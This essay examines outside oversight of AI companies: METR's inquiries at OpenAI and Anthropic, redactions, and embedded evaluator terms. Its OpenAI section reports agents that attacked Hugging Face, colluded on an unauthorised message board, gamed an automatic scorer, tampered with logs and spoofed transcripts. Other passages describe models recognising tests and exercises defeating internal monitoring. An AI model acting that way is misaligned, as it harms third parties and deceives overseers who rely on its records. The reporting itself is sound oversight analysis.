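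Bank examiners have far more legal power than outside evaluators of AI companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that outside oversight of AI companies is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see. METR can't fine Anthropic or question its managers under oath. But it can publish its assessments subject to limited redactions, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports, whereas a bank examiner must keep findings confidential. Secrecy is easier to justify in banking, because publishing the 31 findings on SVB might have started the run on the bank sooner. AI companies have no depositors who could withdraw everything in a day, although publishing some findings could help attackers.

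Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic because large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and long-established procedures. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. He's right about the workload, but JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, so the OCC had one examiner for every 4,000 of them, and Anthropic is a much smaller company. The OCC's 65 people also missed a portfolio whose limit breaches were in their own files, so adding people helps only if somebody has the job of following up.

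Examiners also work with settled rules. A bank has to calculate its capital in a prescribed way, and a trader has either exceeded a trading limit or not. AI companies have no comparable measure of whether a model has a hidden objective. Even the terms of access are unsettled. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. JPMorgan's new model and SVB's bond losses show that a company can satisfy a precise rule and still be in danger, but an examiner could at least recalculate JPMorgan's figure or ask for the current market value of SVB's bonds.

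The hardest difference to fix is that an AI model might behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a bond doesn't change when an examiner looks at it, even if traders lie about it. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* reports that in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspicion in about 13% of automated test scenarios. A resident evaluator has an advantage over a visitor here if the company provides logs of everyday use.

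The model can also affect the evaluators' work directly if they use it to search and summarise the company's internal documents. Six people with thousands of documents to read will be tempted to do this, but it would be like the OCC asking the London traders to summarise their own limit breaches. The evaluators could instead search with another developer's model and read a random sample of the documents themselves.

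## METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

When METR's six evaluators began working inside Anthropic, METR had investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents and was finishing a study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. The three people on the OpenAI investigation had far more evidence than they could read, and METR could not publish a good deal of the evidence it read at Anthropic.

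METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It mainly tests what AI models can do without human help, and it lists evaluations going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Developers cooperated with most of these, but METR has also tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their makers' involvement.

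Donations fund METR, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. It accepts no payment for assessing AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

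No company pays METR a fee, so it doesn't lose income by publishing something a company dislikes. In May, for example, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But a company could still refuse to let METR back in, and METR can't do this kind of investigation from outside.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the tasks. In response, METR called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least to review the companies' own inquiries. It wanted them to find out what motivated the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

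OpenAI let METR investigate this case. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of METR's report, names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and METR published their report on 26 August.

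OpenAI had placed about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart, but the agents used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, says that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole set of tasks. They then worked together for days to make the automatic scorer accept the cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents joined the attack.

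About 500 agents therefore took no part in the plan. At least one refused after deciding that another agent's activity was malicious, but others may never have come across the plan.

The investigators disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. In their reconstruction, as noze reports it, the agents wanted to understand how the scorer worked. This matters for preventing a repeat, because keeping the solutions out of reach removes the temptation only for agents that want the solutions. Agents that want to know what the scorer will accept still have a reason to go looking.

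The evidence for that motive is better than an agent's explanation after the fact, because the agents discussed their plans with one another and the investigators could compare what they wrote with what they did. But as with any written reasoning, an agent may have acted on something it never wrote down, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same aim.

The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators focused mostly on that week. They could establish a good deal about that episode, but not how often agents at OpenAI did similar things in other weeks. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The investigators also couldn't determine from July's messages and logs how training gave the agents their motives, which was the second thing METR had wanted such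 investigations to explain. For comparison, the NTSB took more than a year to report on the Tempe crash, which involved one car and one operator.

### Too much for three people to read

At 30 seconds a message, reading 70,000 messages takes about 583 hours. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, enough to read about 17,000 messages, or roughly a quarter. That assumes all three were there every day and spent no time reading the agents' own transcripts, interviewing OpenAI's staff or writing anything down.

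The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They distrusted the agents' judgement but had little choice if they wanted to cover the whole week. The decision is easier to defend because some uses of an AI reader depend much less on its judgement than others. If an agent reports that a particular message proposes tampering with a log, a person can open that message and check in half a minute, whereas checking that no other message does so requires reading the rest.

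A random sample helps with the second kind of claim. If the investigators picked 500 messages at random from those the AI readers had passed over, reading them would take a little over four hours. If they found nothing important, the rule of three would put the share of important messages among those passed over below 0.6%. With 70,000 messages, that still allows about 420 important ones. This is good enough to support a statement about what the agents mostly talked about, but much less useful for finding out which agent first suggested the attack, because the answer could be in a single message.

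A person should also read the passages that the AI reader considers most serious, as the researcher who caught Anthropic's saboteurs did.

Some of the evidence was also false. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. A person or AI system that takes every transcript at face value will therefore sometimes describe events that never happened. The fakes may be concentrated in the episodes that an investigator cares about, so a given finding doesn't necessarily have a 93% chance of being sound. To verify what an agent did, the investigators needed a second record that the agent couldn't have altered. For the attack itself, Hugging Face would have been one possible source of such a record, because it was the victim and ran its own systems.

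In a post on 6 October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as critical to security, because agents have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. On 22 October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR staff member had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. If an agent can evade monitoring, the records an investigator later reads may omit the most important part of what happened.

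### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second inquiry was about whether Anthropic's models were already speeding up its research. Anthropic uses them to help develop new models, and if better models speed up that work, they could lead to still better ones sooner. METR wanted to know because dangerous abilities could then appear with little warning.

Its staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, nearly eight times the most time the team at OpenAI could have had.

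Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for models it had not released, with sample tasks and answers. METR also received figures on computing power, training efficiency and how much the company spent running AI agents. It could see how many people worked on what, and which staff Anthropic credited with particular advances. It read internal analyses and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. This list comes from METR's own summary, reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic removed the detailed version.

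Anthropic also withheld relevant information from METR in a few cases because it considered the information too sensitive. The two sides had agreed beforehand on a scope for the interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR relied a good deal on two Anthropic researchers, who it believed knew more than anyone else there about measuring the acceleration. They collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR had good reason to use them, but depending on them carries the risk of capture that the New York Fed's staff described.

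Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also supplied free tokens for the project, which METR used mostly for data analysis. This is less worrying than having a company's model summarise that company's documents, because someone can repeat a calculation with other software.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models from different years. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one would be 1.9.

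METR found that Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The ratio between the two rates of progress had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Adding Anthropic's latest internal models, which the public can't use, raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that METR's report calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, someone with only the released models could argue that there was one jump, with a model called Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate.

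A confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about which method to use. METR also tried other reasonable methods, and its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

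The index is also biased towards tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend beyond such "well-specified" tasks to messier ones. But the index could also understate progress. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, or about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. If that test is the better guide to research, AECI missed most of the improvement.

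METR's main conclusion is less precise than its measurement. Staff on the project disagreed, but most thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

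These conclusions contradicted METR's expectations. Researchers usually find that each advance is harder than the last, so a lasting acceleration needs a large increase in something else. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. The conclusions are more persuasive because METR changed its mind after seeing the evidence, but they would persuade more if outsiders could also examine that evidence.

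### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model gave a much higher average estimate, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. A few months earlier, when using Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. METR considered these answers consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but hard to interpret.

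One reason is that Anthropic collected them through informal Slack polls and interviews, so people who were enthusiastic about the model may have been more likely to answer. METR had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for how it framed and divided up the questions. METR also objected that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to questions like these. Employees would have to imagine doing the same work without AI, which some may not have done for a year.

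Even an accurate answer wouldn't directly measure progress. Suppose writing code takes up half of a project, and AI makes that half 12 times as fast. The whole project is then about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish, takes as long as before. Somebody may also be 12 times as productive at work that nobody would have bothered to do without AI.

Something similar seems to be happening at Anthropic. METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work had played a smaller part so far. It saw no evidence that limits on data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of those limits changed several times as it learned more, so it wasn't confident about this either.

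### What Anthropic had told the public

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

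METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public statement was true on that indicator, but readers would probably have assumed that the company was some way short of a doubling, and they could not have found out that it might already have reached one.

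METR's central figures don't clearly contradict Anthropic. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which is also "not yet" two. The dispute is mainly about how much uncertainty Anthropic should have admitted, and it matters because the company has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger study, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra went further in her own name, and thezvi quotes her as saying that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though Anthropic had crossed the line for "dramatic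 acceleration".

Anthropic's statements in September were closer to METR's view. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow down, and Brinsa notes that AI building the next generation of AI was the first concern on his list. The company was open about the general direction. METR added an outside estimate of the size of the speed-up. It also disclosed that Anthropic's private account was less reassuring than its public one, which readers of the August report could not have discovered on their own.

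### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its overall conclusions without restriction. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to thezvi, this included the analysis of what might slow progress down, which is the part a government would most want in order to plan for the next year.

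The public version has a table of important evidence that shows what METR could and could not discuss. It says the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. A table like this stops readers from mistaking the public evidence for all the evidence, but they still can't tell whether a missing item is strong or weak, or whether they would interpret it as METR did.

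METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for a question of this importance. thezvi reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could make public. That may be so, but the redacted evidence is unlikely to be conclusive if the people who read it found it ambiguous.

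Earlier reviews left the public with fewer gaps of this kind.

| Review | What METR could examine | What the public could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions | The passages that Anthropic cut, which METR had read |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report said so |
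| Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, May 2026 | A draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal tests and survey data that Anthropic's argument relied on |
| The Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Agents' behaviour and reasoning in July | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report said so |
| Anthropic's rate of progress, November 2026 | Internal scores, research records, surveys and interviews | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

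In the first of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic wrote the risk assessment and METR commented on it. By comparing two drafts, METR could judge whether Anthropic had cut anything that would have changed a reader's mind. METR wrote the assessment itself for the four-company exercise, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies decided what non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

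METR's May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, explains that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on but relied heavily on evidence that was never public, which can make a report as hard to check as heavy redaction would.

The investigations in the table had different subjects, so the table isn't evidence of a steady decline in openness. Details of how OpenAI's agents cheated on a test are embarrassing but don't help a competitor train a better model, while a description of what is speeding up Anthropic's research might help.

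Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions when the report came out, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that Anthropic redacted a lot and that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he writes that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show others how to develop AI faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. He adds that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which match his.

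The roadmap argument is a good one against publishing the details. If the danger is that AI research is accelerating, publishing instructions for accelerating it makes little sense. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public later that month and, like any company, wants to protect its methods. Safety concerns and commercial interests lead to the same redactions, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before is a safety warning, but investors may well have taken it as good news.

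The argument applies less to showing the evidence to a few more people in confidence. A second group of evaluators could read the full 100 pages and say whether they agree, without publishing anything that would help a competitor. The EU's top court took a similar approach to trade secrets in credit scoring. thezvi wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the report. But more readers mean more chances of a leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

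### What a reader can verify

Someone with only the public reports can't fully verify any of the five claims that an external liaison might confirm, for reasons that differ by claim.

To confirm METR's conclusion about Anthropic, a reader would need the scores of Models 2, 3 and 4 and the tasks behind them. Anyone can test the released models, but those show the least acceleration. METR itself worked mostly from data that Anthropic had collected. The sample tasks and answers gave METR some chance to spot a mistake in the scores, and the interviews could have exposed a contradiction, but a reader has neither the samples nor the interviews.

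The stated reason for the acceleration is AI. METR gives this a guess of 80%, which it calls substantially uncertain, and Anthropic removed much of what the guess was based on. The Hugging Face report gives readers more evidence, because OpenAI withheld little that mattered to the conclusions, but readers still see only the messages that the investigators chose to quote out of 70,000.

Neither inquiry tried to measure how rare errors are. METR went to OpenAI because something had gone badly wrong there, and one bad week isn't enough to estimate an error rate. The episode does count against the last claim, that a system behaves the same when unobserved. An attack involving 700 agents is enough to refute a company's blanket assurance that its agents stay within their limits, even though one good week couldn't verify that assurance. The attack took place during an evaluation, so it doesn't show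 what the same agents would do in everyday work.

For most of this, readers have to rely on METR's attestation. It is more credible than Anthropic's own because METR takes no fee, has seen the evidence, and has twice said publicly that an Anthropic risk report was less solid than it looked. How much more credible depends on how well METR interpreted ambiguous evidence, which readers can't judge from its conclusions.

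McCandlish said on 5 November that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress. People could then compare two accounts of the same data, though both would leave out whatever Anthropic considers too sensitive. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted pages after a fixed time. A method that gives a company an advantage in 2026 will probably be common knowledge a few years later, and readers could then check whether METR's conclusions were justified.

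## The terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators

Anthropic could remove so much of METR's evidence in November because METR had agreed beforehand to let it. A nonprofit like METR has no legal right to enter an AI company, so its contract determines what its staff can see, whom they can question and what they can publish. These contracts have often given the company the final say. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the results, as METR (2026) disclosed in a note at the top of that account.

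That summer OpenAI restricted what outside evaluators could publish more than what they could see. The researchers from METR and Redwood who tested its internal monitoring could examine internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not disclose the redactions on their own, so readers could not tell whether the summary was complete.

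### The promises of September 2026

In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reports that he wrote they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match the commitment. OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, and within days the company added that they should have "editorial independence".

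"Employee-like" access is a vague term because employees differ in what they can see. An employee who studies how models behave, for example, may see the training code but not the legal files. An evaluator needs roughly the access of one kind of employee, plus the freedom to publish findings, which employees don't normally have. Anthropic was more specific a week later in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), where it said that embedded evaluators would watch models in training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, speak directly to staff, and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments.

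On 29 September President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document that includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the signatories didn't specify how the evaluations should work. A company could arguably comply by hiring a consultant for a week. Amodei and Altman had promised much more than that.

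In a public letter in September, evaluators tried to set their own minimum terms, asking for control over their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. An AI company can retaliate against an evaluator without suing, by inviting someone else next time.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

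Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

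Customer data, legally privileged communications and model architecture (the design of the network) remain off limits. Few people would object to keeping customers' conversations private, but doing so withholds much of the record of everyday use that an evaluator needs to check whether a model behaves the same when unobserved. METR can study how Claude behaves when Anthropic's engineers use it, but Claude may behave differently in a benefits office.

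Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture from outside evaluators because they may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, if the stakes justify it. The stakes sometimes will. For example, if engineers redesigned a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down, its written reasoning would become a poorer guide to its decisions, and an evaluator who didn't know about the redesign might still trust it.

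METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, without revealing the redacted content. These terms restrict Anthropic more than those for METR's study of Anthropic's research, which began in August and let the company redact any non-public information. The heavy redactions in that report are therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic will use its narrower right.

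METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation with whatever access the company decides to give, and needs the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can dispute in public. The highest level adds employee-like access.

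SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic wants newer partners to first show that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. Some probation is sensible, especially when a careless paragraph could help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic decides when the probation ends, so an evaluator that wants more access and freedom has a reason not to annoy the company.

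### Paying Accenture

On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI firm that the consultancy Accenture bought in 2026. Faculty's tasks will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

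Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says an evaluator needs to be independent, meaning that it holds no shares in Anthropic and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. A firm that Anthropic pays for the evaluation may not meet this standard.

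The fee may be a smaller problem than Accenture's work helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could lose Anthropic as a client with little effect. But the blog post *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator* (claudenews, 2026) describes Accenture as a customer for Claude Code and a partner in deploying Anthropic's models. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture would have to explain it to clients it had advised to use Claude.

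Anthropic answers that a firm's experience of how companies use AI can help it evaluate AI. This is plausible for some questions. Faculty's parent company probably knows more than METR does about how a large insurer connects Claude to its claims system, and it can supply more staff than a nonprofit can. But an evaluator doesn't need to share in a product's profits to understand how people use it. In October, Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

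### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It divided the work by subject among four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions |
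| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | One training run |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Models, documents and staff that OpenAI approves |

Apollo's assignment is the most ambitious. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't provoke them into trying, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will have training data, intermediate versions of models and records of flagged behaviour. A single log could refute the claim that models haven't tried subversion during internal use.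 To confirm it, Apollo would need adequate records of all that use, but its access covers only the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to.

OpenAI limited METR's assessment to one reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. METR decides what to look for within that run and how. In October, METR had proposed a broader survey of the ways a developer's models misbehave, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on agreement about its scope.

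The largest run is a reasonable place to start, because a model under strong pressure to score well may learn to cheat. But if METR finds nothing there, it will have learned little about OpenAI's other runs. Because OpenAI and METR had to agree on the run, METR can't choose one at random, as the housing liaison should be able to do with benefit decisions.

Transluce will check OpenAI's tests rather than its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will review how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and exploiting flaws in a scoring system. OpenAI relies on these tests for every model, so a gap in them could matter more than one bad result. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to follow this review with about eight weeks of work in early 2027,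 when Transluce would also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's work is harder to classify as outside checking. It will help OpenAI find faults during training and improve its models. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. thezvi calls this contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is slight evidence of its independence, but Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it might receive another offer.

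### Facts learned from employees

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to freely. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at the company approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't chosen.

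Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system flagged a model for deleting logs in May, and that a manager dismissed the alert because a deadline was close. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing, and it could look for the alert and the record of who closed it. If OpenAI refuses and Apollo finds no record, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account, but it can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

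The rule requiring independent proof has some merit because it pushes Apollo towards verification. Employees misremember things and pass on rumours, so an assessor who published every story would sometimes be wrong. But the record of a dismissed alert may show who closed it and not why, and the manager's reason is the sort of fact an assessor can learn only through conversation.

Asking for attestation also reveals to OpenAI what somebody said. If only a few approved employees worked on the model in question, managers might guess who talked. An engineer who realises this will be careful, and Apollo may never hear the story. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would address this problem more directly than any right to describe a refusal.

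### The two companies compared

The table sets Anthropic's terms for METR beside OpenAI's for its four assessors, using the six conditions for an effective liaison.

| Condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no fee | OpenAI chose all four and in many cases approves individual team members |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | Selected models, records and staff for each subject |
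| Competence | METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports | Apollo and METR had tested OpenAI's models before; Goodfire specialises in models' internal activity |
| Time | Six people; no end date reported | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Authority | None reported over training or release | None reported over training or release |
| Freedom to report | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

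Anthropic offers better terms than OpenAI on access and probably on time, but the comparison favours Anthropic because it uses METR's terms, which are the best Anthropic gives any evaluator. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything. Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI agreed not to redact or withhold evidence simply because it is unfavourable, although it can do so to protect intellectual property or security, or if sharing is technically infeasible. A finding can easily be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, so Apollo's right to explain a redaction may be more useful than OpenAI's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

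Dividing the work among four organisations also has an advantage, since one team may catch what another misses. But thezvi points out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. In its September account, Anthropic described this kind of check as one of the main purposes of embedding evaluators. It requires someone who can follow a decision from one department to the next.

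### The charge that OpenAI broke its promise

Critics responded within a day. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what is investigated.

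OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true within each subject, but employees have access to a broader range of subjects and can usually ask a colleague a question without checking a list first. Based on the published terms, OpenAI has not yet given anyone the access Altman promised.

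OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the assessments as supporting its commitments under the Accord, which are much easier to meet than the pledge. thezvi thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the pledge, though he welcomes the programme and hopes it will lead to something better.

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three see the November terms as a retreat and think they make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate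 when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

The three dismissed employees knew how OpenAI dealt with outsiders, but having just lost their jobs, they may judge the company harshly. The public can't tell from their accounts whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outside investigators. An approved employee who isn't sure exactly what is allowed will probably say less than the rules permit.

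### Control over what evaluators publish

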